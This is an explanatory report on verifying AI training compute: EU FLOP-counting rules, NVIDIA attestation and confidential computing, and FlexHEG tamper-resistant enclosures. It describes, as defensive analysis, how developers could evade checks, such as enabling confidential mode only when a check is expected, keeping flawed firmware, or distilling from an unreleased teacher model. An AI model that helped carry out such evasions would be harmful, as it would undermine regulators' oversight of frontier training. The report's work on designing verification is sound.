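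The amount of compute outside the logged production runs can be large. The project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an update of the Swiss models, was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, and the logged production runs account for roughly 2 million of them. The rest covers experimentation, post-training, evaluation and some unlogged phases, and a definition of training compute has to specify how to treat it.

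That update also shows how starting from existing weights affects the total, because the Commission includes the compute that produced them. The 70-billion-parameter version continued training for 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would add about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips worked as efficiently as in the original run. With the original 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, the total comes to about 8.5 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues would exempt weights that a developer downloads free from someone else, partly because their history is often impossible to trace. To stop developers from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as exempt, they suggest counting the compute behind anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

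**Synthetic data and distillation.** Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Producing a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A model with 400 billion active parameters would therefore need 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If the developer kept only one token in ten, a trillion usable tokens would require 8 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the way to the EU's threshold. Whether rejected tokens count can therefore determine whether a model crosses that threshold.

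In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data still counts. Casper and colleagues object to this kind of exemption, citing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of less than $6 million. That figure excluded DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model it had learned from. A company could similarly use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train an unreleased teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train the student it sells, and the student's reported total would be below the threshold. However, counting all of a teacher's training compute toward every student would count the same training many times, and neither rule measures how much the student gained from the teacher.

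**Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.** After pretraining, developers adjust a model by fine-tuning it on much smaller sets of examples or by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. If the model makes four attempts for every one it trains on, each trained token takes about 14 FLOP per active parameter, with 8 used to generate the attempts and 6 to train on one. Applying the short formula to the trained tokens alone would leave out the 8 FLOP for generation, which is more than half of the compute.

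Under the Commission's general rule, the compute used to generate the attempts should count because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities. Developers may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts. The guidelines have no explicit rule for the compute used to run it.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage it. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check, since the same fine-tuning may also make a model more useful. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts all training that updates the model's parameters. Its rule is easier to apply and probably burdens developers little where fine-tuning is a small part of total training compute.

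Many of these disputes would matter less if developers itemised their compute reports, as Casper and colleagues propose. A regulator with separate figures for pretraining, synthetic data, teacher models and experiments could apply a different rule later without asking for a new count. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write data, which needs no compute, instead of generating it more cheaply with a model, which uses a lot.

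### How much error to allow

The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. They must document their assumptions. For Apertus, the short formula falls easily within that margin, but the estimate based on 50 percent utilisation falls outside it because the detailed count is 37 percent below that estimate.

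A margin this wide matters only near a threshold. The updated Apertus, calculated at 8.5 × 10^24, could have a true figure of up to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The same is possible for any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a more detailed calculation in that range. The Forum similarly suggests starting with a rough hardware estimate and using the result to decide whether more precision is worthwhile. Its rough estimate multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation, so it is an upper bound. For Apertus, it gives three times the detailed count.

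The Forum's 5 percent limit applies to simplifications, such as ignoring minor parts of the network, not to the error in the total. The short formula's simplifications would slightly exceed that limit for Apertus.

### Comparing FLOP between chips

The Forum and the Commission both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The Forum's reason is that capability depends mainly on how many operations a developer performs. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would also let a developer halve its reported total by switching from 16 bits to 8, even if the resulting model were just as good.

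Training with fewer bits can produce a worse model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues switched the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Apertus to 8-bit arithmetic late in its pretraining, which made training 26 percent faster. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's error had risen noticeably, and they went back to the earlier version. They later achieved more stable 8-bit training with a modified network design. Counting operations equally, regardless of bit width, is the better rule for training compute because developers are unlikely to keep a format that damages their model.

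US export controls rate a chip's capacity by its total processing performance, which is its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 gets about the same score at 16 bits as at 8, because halving the bits doubles the speed. A manufacturer therefore cannot make such a chip look more or less powerful by choosing which format to quote.

A broader objection is that FLOP are becoming a less meaningful measure as chip designs diverge. Groq's inference chips, for example, keep their data in fast memory on the processor instead of in high-bandwidth memory, and can move it at 150 terabytes per second. FuriosaAI's accelerators use tensor contraction, an operation on grids of numbers with more than two dimensions, and can do more with each piece of data they fetch. Two chips with the same peak FLOP/s may therefore deliver very different amounts of useful work.

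This is a serious problem for measures of capacity and for the hardware formula, because a utilisation figure from NVIDIA's GPUs may be wrong for another design. It is much less serious for training compute counted from the model, because a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, and its advantage is that it moves less data. Training Apertus on a different chip would change the time and energy needed, but the algorithmic count would still be 6.74 × 10^24.

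A more radical alternative is to measure how much uncertainty each operation removes about its result. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero would count as zero compute, and the same scale could cover 4-bit, 64-bit and even analogue chips. However, the measurement would depend on the numbers passing through the chip, so an inspector would need information about the developer's data to check it.

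## Proving a chip's identity and software: secure boot and attestation

A total reported by an accelerator is of little use unless the recipient knows that a genuine chip produced it and what firmware the chip was running. Some accelerators already have features that can establish both, and NVIDIA's H100 is the best-documented example. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how these features work, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and compared them with the company's papers and patents.

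### From the fused key to running firmware

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the device identity key, into fuses on each H100. Nobody can change the key afterwards. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each chip, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Further certificates link this one to NVIDIA's root certificate, which the company signs itself and a verifier has to take on trust.

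The chip's root of trust consists of the fused key and the permanent start-up code in the silicon. If someone extracted the key, NVIDIA could only revoke the chip's certificate, because a software update could not repair the damage.

Secure boot is a series of signature checks. When the H100 starts, its permanent code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. In some servers, a separate security chip also checks this firmware. The host then supplies the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU. The firmware already running checks a small loader, and the loader checks the main program. The owner controls the host but cannot produce NVIDIA's signature, so they cannot substitute other firmware. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents any change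 to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, which may still contain mistakes. Old versions also keep their valid signatures after NVIDIA finds a flaw in them. Rollback protection addresses this by storing a version number in secure memory. The device then runs only firmware with a higher number, as Petrie and Aarne explain. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets an owner reset an operation counter, and version 8 fixes it. Once the stored number is 7, version 7 will no longer start. An ordinary customer would want the fix anyway, but an owner hiding a training run would prefer the flawed version.

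Secure boot also lets NVIDIA decide which firmware its chips can run. A regulator that wanted to add a counting function to the firmware would need NVIDIA to sign it.

### One attestation exchange

Secure boot happens inside the machine, where outsiders cannot observe it. Attestation gives them evidence of it. The H100 does this with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up by combining its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The chip then uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

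Suppose a regulator wants to check a GPU that a company has entered in an official register. As in other attestation protocols, the regulator's computer sends a random number with its request so that the company cannot answer with an old report. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects the GPU's chain of five certificates and checks each signature. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
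2. The verifier sends the random number and asks for a report.
3. The GPU assembles a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It adds the firmware and driver versions and the random number, and signs everything with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
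5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's lists of expected hashes for those versions, checks the signatures on the lists and compares the hashes. If any of them differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails.

The exchange relies on five kinds of signature, including the one that secure boot has already checked.

| What is signed | Whose key | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | NVIDIA's | NVIDIA approved this firmware |
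| Device identity certificate | NVIDIA's | The identity key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Attestation certificate | The chip's identity key | The attestation key belongs to that GPU |
| Report | The chip's attestation key | That GPU produced the report after receiving this request |
| Reference values | NVIDIA's | NVIDIA expects these hashes for this version |

If every check succeeds, the regulator knows that a particular GPU has started with particular versions of NVIDIA's firmware. Outdated firmware can still pass, because the verifier uses the reference values for whichever version is listed in the report, so the regulator must set a minimum version. The company might also forward the request to a different H100, whose signatures would be just as valid, so the regulator must compare the identity in the certificate with the one in the register. Since every chip has its own key, the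 company cannot register one GPU twice, but the exchange alone does not show where the GPU is.

The company must not run the verifier itself, because it could falsely report a pass. NVIDIA offers a remote attestation service that can do the verification instead. A regulator could also run its own verifier, but it would still depend on NVIDIA for the certificates, revocation notices and reference values. A US regulator may accept that dependence, but a state that regards the United States as an adversary has more reason to object, because NVIDIA could sign reference values for firmware with a hidden function.

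### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips

The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver but not the program that trains a model. The verifier also needs evidence from the server's CPU to prove which program ran. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV can create a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server with its own encrypted memory that the server's operator cannot read or alter. This is a trusted execution environment, and running work inside one is called confidential computing. The CPU signs a measurement of the software that it loads into the virtual machine. If that software includes the training program, the measurement is evidence of which program started.

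Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud provider. In governance, it could also let a developer prove claims about a training run without handing over the model. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using trusted execution environments to build credible records of how a model was trained.

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Although Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation on the H100, the chip can produce signed reports in its confidential mode. In this mode, software encrypts data travelling between the CPU and GPU, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out of most of the GPU's memory and control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent returned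 a non-zero value, compared with 0.02 percent, or 1,042 addresses, in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones posed a risk.

Data has to be unencrypted inside the GPU while the chip works on it, so its protection there depends on access controls and on the difficulty of probing the chip's package.

NVIDIA has extended GPU confidential computing beyond a single GPU. The H100 system that Gu and colleagues tested was limited to one GPU, and papers from 2025 often describe the technology as having that limit.

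| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original confidential mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the NVLink connections unencrypted for speed, although NVIDIA extended attestation to the NVLink switches. Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but the software came later. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user could not get the links to appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The thread later records eight-GPU B200 systems working with a newer driver.

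NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat, and now describes it as in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single security domain for the rack's 72 GPUs, its 36 CPUs and the connections between them, so a verifier has to combine evidence from all these devices. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference, included an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

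Even a protected rack is small compared with a frontier cluster, since 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 racks of 72 or 12,500 servers of eight. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain that Blackwell's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card. Data moving between servers has to pass through both CPUs over a much slower encrypted path. A newer standard called TDISP would allow protected direct transfers, but the GPU, CPU and network card all have to support it. The CC Summit talk also covered an NVIDIA solution for confidential computing across several nodes.

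### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200s, with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed inference by about 1 to 3 percent when the software was well configured, and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software that lacked the necessary changes. Training steps took 11 to 13 percent longer in 16-bit arithmetic and 24 percent longer in 8-bit.

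The arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Some of the delay arose because encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sent to the GPU. A test program that sent 181 separate commands per step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. Bundling them into one command reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. This explains much of the gap between standard and well-configured inference.

Bundling does not help with traffic between GPUs. Encryption slowed direct transfers over NVLink by 11 to 18 percent, and training involves a lot of this traffic. Inference performance also fell when answers were short, by about 14 percent with eight GPUs and 256-token answers. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so the delay takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

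NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal inference performance, but its B300 results show throughput falling by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the workload.

These losses are probably acceptable for inference. They are harder to justify for training, where they exceed the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne guessed would be tolerable under regulation. If the 16-bit result held across a whole cluster, a 100-day training run would take 111 to 113 days. Traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure, could make the delay longer.

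Confidential mode also affects compute estimates based on hardware. In one of the 16-bit tests, each GPU's speed fell from 627 to 550 trillion FLOP/s for the same training calculation. Multiplying the longer running time by the normal utilisation would overestimate the compute by about 14 percent.

Full confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which is a more awkward problem for measurement. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker could use them to infer what a workload is doing. A development mode leaves the counters available, but NVIDIA intends it for improving software. A governance counter would have to keep working in full confidential mode and pass its total to the verifier without exposing detailed readings to the host.

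### Known weaknesses and open designs

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments, including ones from Intel and AMD. The vendors have fixed some of the flaws with firmware updates. In response to other findings, they have said their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

NVIDIA likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that its confidential mode addresses. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's locks and staff, but not for a regulator who distrusts the data centre's owner. This is the main reason designers of governance hardware also want a protective enclosure. A weakness in the CPU is also enough to undermine the GPU's protection, because the confidential virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data and controls the GPU.

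NVIDIA's secrecy makes its system harder to assess. Gu and colleagues could not be certain which of two security processors inside the GPU performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents named different ones. They also could not fully assess the route used by CUDA, NVIDIA's main programming platform, because much of its software is closed-source. They did find that some control information travelled unencrypted between the CPU and the GPU, and reported this to NVIDIA.

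Two open-source projects offer alternative designs for the root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed, is a smaller block that can be built into a larger processor such as a GPU. Anyone can examine either design for flaws and back doors, but this does not prove that the factory built the chip to that design. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend using one of the two in FlexHEG's guarantee processor.

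A shared design could also help a regulator verify accelerators from different companies. NVIDIA's certificates do not cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's Instinct GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors. A regulator would have to establish for each one who holds the signing keys, which firmware the report measures and who publishes the reference values. It could not rely on the server CPU's support for confidential computing, because the CPU's report does not prove the identity or firmware of an attached accelerator.

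### What a passed check leaves open

Attestation covers only the chips that respond, so a regulator has to find undeclared chips by other means. Even on a declared chip, approved software can serve a purpose that nobody approved. A general training program has the same hash whether it is training a small translation model or a much larger system for designing weapons, if the measurement excludes the model's size and training data. Measuring the settings would reveal a change in the model's size. A hash of the training data would let a verifier recognise a dataset it already knew, but would not reveal what a new one contains. The approved program would have to check or record its inputs, and the verifier would have to trust those records.

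Attestation can also miss what a chip does between checks. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and an owner can switch confidential mode off and reset the GPU. A company that expected a check every Monday could run its chips in confidential mode that day and without it for the rest of the week. With 10,000 H100-class chips, five such weeks would be enough to pass the EU's threshold. Unannounced checks would make this riskier for the company. A signed record of every reset would reveal the practice if the chip kept the record where the owner could not erase it.

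## Adding an independent processor and a protective enclosure

Attestation shows which firmware and software a chip has started, but it leaves no lasting record of how the chip is used afterwards. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no sealed log for keeping such a record. The FlexHEG design would add two components to address this. A guarantee processor would monitor the accelerator, compare its activity with agreed rules and sign claims about the results. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and the accelerator from anyone who tries to open or probe them. Petrie and Aarne keep the two components separate so that different organisations can design and make them, which could matter to states that distrust each other's suppliers.

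### What the guarantee processor does

An accelerator is too complicated, and its design too valuable, for its maker to open it fully to outside inspectors. A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler, so its designers could publish everything about it without giving away the accelerator's trade secrets.

The processor can also keep private data inside the enclosure by examining a model or its training records there and releasing only a signed conclusion. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, it reduces a full description of a training run to the statement that a model with a particular hash was trained with fewer than a set number of FLOP.

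To check that the accelerator did the work its software declared, the guarantee processor would repeat some of the calculations. A Blackwell GPU divides its arithmetic among 192 units called streaming multiprocessors, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match the speed of one of them. That is about 0.5 percent of the GPU's speed, or some 13 trillion operations per second if the GPU performs 2.5 × 10^15. A basic security chip such as OpenTitan is far too slow for that. Petrie and Aarne say a slower processor might be workable, but the more of the accelerator's work the guarantee processor has to repeat, the harder it is to keep small and easy to audit.

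Petrie and Aarne's list of goals includes an accurate clock and controlled updates. The processor also needs a secure source of random numbers, enough memory for months of logs, and protection against voltage glitches, which could let unauthorised firmware pass a signature check.

### Where to put it

Petrie and Aarne compare several places for the guarantee processor, including four that already have processors or may soon have them.

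| Location | What it can observe | Ease of auditing | Ease of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main die (the accelerator's own silicon) | Potentially everything in the chip | Hard if the circuits are proprietary, easier for a separate open block | Needs the manufacturer's firmware or a new chip design |
| High-bandwidth memory | Weights and other working data | Simpler than the accelerator | Needs a new generation of memory |
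| Network card | Traffic between servers, and GPU memory over PCIe | Usually simpler than a CPU | A third party could supply a replacement card |
| Server control module | Power and other board readings, perhaps GPU memory | An open module could replace the existing one | Easiest, because it plugs in and affects performance little |

The main die offers the best access to the signals and is the hardest place to tamper with, because the signals never leave the chip. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which can access the whole chip, including its memory controllers. NVIDIA could give these processors a monitoring function through a firmware update, but outsiders would then have to trust a proprietary chip again.

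Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator die also prevents smugglers from diverting accelerators that don't have one yet. If the processor were a separate chip, the manufacturer would have to pair the two cryptographically so that the accelerator won't run without the processor.

High-bandwidth memory contains little or no programmable computing hardware today, although Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some. A guarantee processor placed in this memory could take snapshots of the weights, and it would transfer fairly easily between accelerator designs. It would not cover chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory, such as Groq's. Another possible location is the server control module, which manages the machine and monitors its power. This module is easy to replace, but it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

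Petrie and Aarne favour the network card for a project run by third parties. Network cards carry the data that a large training run has to send between servers. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 handles 800 gigabits per second and already has programmable processors and encryption circuits. Data-centre operators can replace the card without replacing the GPU. Amazon fits its own cards in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, and its Nitro cards already serve as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Engineers could later move the same open design to another part of the accelerator.

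The card has drawbacks. Large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption hardware, which would be expensive to replace. When the card reads GPU memory over PCIe, the data passes through several other components, where a sophisticated attacker might falsify it. NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such reads.

The card also cannot monitor the NVLink traffic inside a rack. This matters less for very large training runs, because a single rack would take years to complete one. If 72 GPUs each had a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they would need about 4.4 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A developer who wants to finish sooner has to connect several racks, and the traffic between them passes through the network cards. Enforcing a rule with a much lower compute limit, or one about what a model is trained to do, would require monitoring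 inside the rack.

### The interlock

A device attached to the side of an accelerator has to rely on the readings it receives. An interlock sits on the main data path, so everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it. It handles the same data the accelerator uses, and if it stops passing that data on, the accelerator can no longer contribute to a larger computation.

An interlock's position is useful because a single accelerator reveals little about the project it belongs to, since it performs matrix multiplications whether it is one of eight chips or one of 100,000. The movement of data between chips shows which ones are working together. An interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes the interlock easier to adapt to a new design whose maker will not explain how it works.

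A network card alone does not fully meet this definition, because the server's CPU sends commands to the GPU by another route and NVLink provides a third. One solution is to enclose the whole server or rack, so that these routes stay inside the protected area. Racks also connect to storage, the internet and a management network, and the designers would have to guard those connections too.

An interlock must keep up with the traffic it handles. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, which connects it to the wider network. An interlock at the memory would have to handle more than 20 times as much data as one at the PCIe connection, and each new generation of accelerators would raise the requirement. In the least demanding version, the guarantee processor only reads data from a buffer, and other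 hardware does the encryption.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Once data leaves an enclosure, someone could read it, alter it or redirect it to an undeclared chip. The guarantee processors therefore encrypt it and decide which devices receive the keys. Petrie and Aarne describe the following procedure:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each.
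2. Each guarantee processor finds the devices on this list to which it must send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can ask an outside governance system, which may refuse permission or limit the bandwidth and duration, or it can look them up in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
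6. Each recipient recovers the session key with its own private key, and can check that the sender also has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into its decryption hardware, and the accelerators can start exchanging data.

Public-key encryption is slow, so the devices use it only to deliver the session keys. They protect the data itself with AES-GCM, a fast method in which both sides hold the same key. AES-GCM also adds a short tag to each message so the recipient can detect any change.

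Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. If 1,000 accelerators all communicated with each other, they would need 1,000 session keys, compared with 499,500 if each pair had its own. However, an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session keys of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries.

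Some network switches add numbers from many accelerators as they pass them on. They cannot do this with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors too.

The choice in step 3 has political consequences. An outside governance system would receive the layout of every cluster before the cluster began work, which could help verify a treaty, but the system could also block a state from using its own chips. The stored table avoids dependence on an outside system, but someone has to compile it, and a false entry could admit an unmonitored device to the cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring the manufacture of the devices publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

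### How much computing the encryption takes

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing it with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. AES with a 256-bit key processes the data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The authentication tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The cost is then:

Share of the chip's peak = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

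| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of H100 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11% |

(The PCIe line in their report shows the memory bandwidth by mistake, but its result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 GB/s.)

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. They support choosing the network card, since encrypting traffic there takes little computation and encrypting memory traffic takes a lot. They count only arithmetic and leave out delays such as the slower NVLink transfers in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Good hardware can hide part of the delay, because AES-GCM lets a device prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives.

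If the hardware is too slow to authenticate everything, it could authenticate a random sample. The sender and recipient share a secret list of which blocks of data carry a genuine tag, and the remaining blocks carry a fake one that looks the same. If recipients check 1 percent of blocks, an attacker who alters 300 blocks has about a 95 percent chance of being caught. An attacker who needs to change only one block would usually succeed, so Petrie and Aarne propose always authenticating the most important messages, such as reported operation counts. This version also leaves the data readable to anyone who taps the cable.

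### Seals, meshes and keys that disappear

The simplest physical protection is a seal that shows whether someone has opened the equipment, combined with cameras that record continuously. Nuclear inspectors use both, and data centres usually have cameras already. Some older seals can reportedly be defeated, but an owner would struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

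Stronger enclosures detect an attack while it is happening. Designers can embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls and continuously measure its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends radio signals through the inside of a device and records how they arrive. Opening the device changes this pattern and triggers an alarm. Petrie and Aarne caution that the system's developers had tested detection only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and sudden changes in temperature. All of these systems need a battery so that an attacker cannot disable them by unplugging the machine.

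A physically unclonable function (PUF) works without a battery. It derives a secret key from small physical variations that nobody can reproduce, for example in a mesh built into the enclosure wall. Damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer regenerate the key it needs to sign claims or decrypt its data. Generating the key can take seconds, though, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. The key also passes through the device's circuits when in use, where an attacker with very fine probes might read it.

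The right response to an alarm depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the keys keeps stored data secret and stops the device from signing false claims, but the accelerator may still work. To uphold a guarantee about future use, the enclosure must also disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using capacitors to apply a damaging voltage to it, or large numbers of one-time switches called antifuses. Engineers could add the capacitors to existing boards, but the manufacturer would have to build the antifuses into the silicon. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, proposed a commercial detonator small enough to fit inside a standard GPU heatsink. Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that create no serious new safety hazard, which counts against the detonator.

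If an enclosure destroys the accelerator when it detects tampering, false alarms are expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year. A saboteur who learned to trigger the alarm remotely could destroy far more.

### What existing enclosures can withstand

Similar enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades. The US government certifies such devices under the FIPS 140 standard, whose highest rating is level 4. IBM and the materials company Gore developed a tamper-responsive package that meets the physical requirements for that level, according to the trade publication CircuitNet. Four level 4 devices, from IBM and Private Machines, were on sale in April 2025 by the count of Petrie and Aarne. They knew of no successful public attack on any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM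 model.

Certification does not show whether an enclosure would stop a state. Petrie and Aarne think that state laboratories can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that outsiders cannot say how much it would cost them to defeat each additional device. That cost is decisive if an attacker needs thousands of altered chips, but it matters much less to a thief who may need to open only one device to copy a model's weights.

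Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* concludes that enclosures probably cannot stop overt adversaries. They are described as most promising against covert ones, who may give up if tampering is likely to fail or be discovered.

### Heat and repairs

Accelerators produce far more heat than cryptographic processors. Petrie and colleagues considered an H100-sized chip that gives off 700 watts through a solid copper wall 2 centimetres thick. The temperature difference across a wall is:

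Difference = power × thickness / (area × conductivity)

With an area of 820 square millimetres and copper's conductivity of 401 watts per metre per degree, the chip side would be about 43 °C hotter than the outside. If the cooling system held the outside at 20 °C, the chip would run at about 63 °C, which is acceptable. The calculation leaves out the resistance to heat flow at each joint between materials, which would make the chip hotter. More powerful chips would also have less temperature margin. NVIDIA's B200 uses 1,200 watts, which would produce a difference of 73 °C over the same area, although the B200's larger silicon area would reduce this.

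A thinner wall conducts heat better but has less space for sensors. Alternatively, the cooling system could sit inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid circuit at the boundary. Air-cooled machines need openings, through which an attacker could insert a tool. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, a manual for a device that protects cryptographic keys, describes how baffles behind the air vents block such tools, but the device's certified security boundary covers only a module inside the box.

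Repairs are harder to reconcile with security, because ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about 14 interruptions a year, while an enclosure around a single GPU would have about one every five years. Many interruptions do not require a technician to touch the hardware, but technicians would still need to open a rack far more often than a single-GPU enclosure.

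Engineers can, however, design and install large enclosures faster because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip. Owners could also include spare GPUs and leave failed ones in place. This approach works better in NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. But an attacker who opens a rack gains access to every chip in it. Longview left applicants to investigate whether to enclose a chip, board, tray or rack.

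### Flaws added in design or manufacture

An enclosure does not protect against weaknesses introduced before it is sealed. States that use FlexHEG to verify a treaty might help design it, and one of them could add a subtle flaw, such as a wall that lets a particular type of laser through. Even if the design contains no deliberate flaws, a factory could depart from it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to make this harder. The first is to publish the design and compare it with detailed scans of randomly selected chips. Inspectors could then find a back door even if every chip has the same one, provided that the scans are detailed enough to show the difference from the design.

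Some of the checks could also run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits users configure after manufacture. Its regular structure makes physical changes easier to spot, and a factory cannot easily plant an exploitable flaw when it does not know how the buyer will arrange the circuits.

Another option is to buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers. Three processors could run the same instructions, with the majority result accepted, so an attacker would have to corrupt two of them to authorise a false claim. If the accelerator instead stopped at any disagreement, one corrupt processor could sabotage it.

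*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences available from design through manufacture and finds none sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and neutral organisations to do the verification. Guarantee processors would be good candidates for strict checks because they are relatively simple and so much depends on them.

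*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a competing design intended to avoid a shared trusted chip. Taps would record network traffic, and isolated facilities would later check random samples of it. Fast hardware would repeat the calculations, while small separate devices would handle security-critical steps such as hashing and comparison. This reduces the number of components whose failure could ruin the system, but facilities must keep the records and have the capacity to repeat the work.

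### Prototypes and funding

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build an open-source demonstration from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use from outside, an approach that needs much less access than an interlock.

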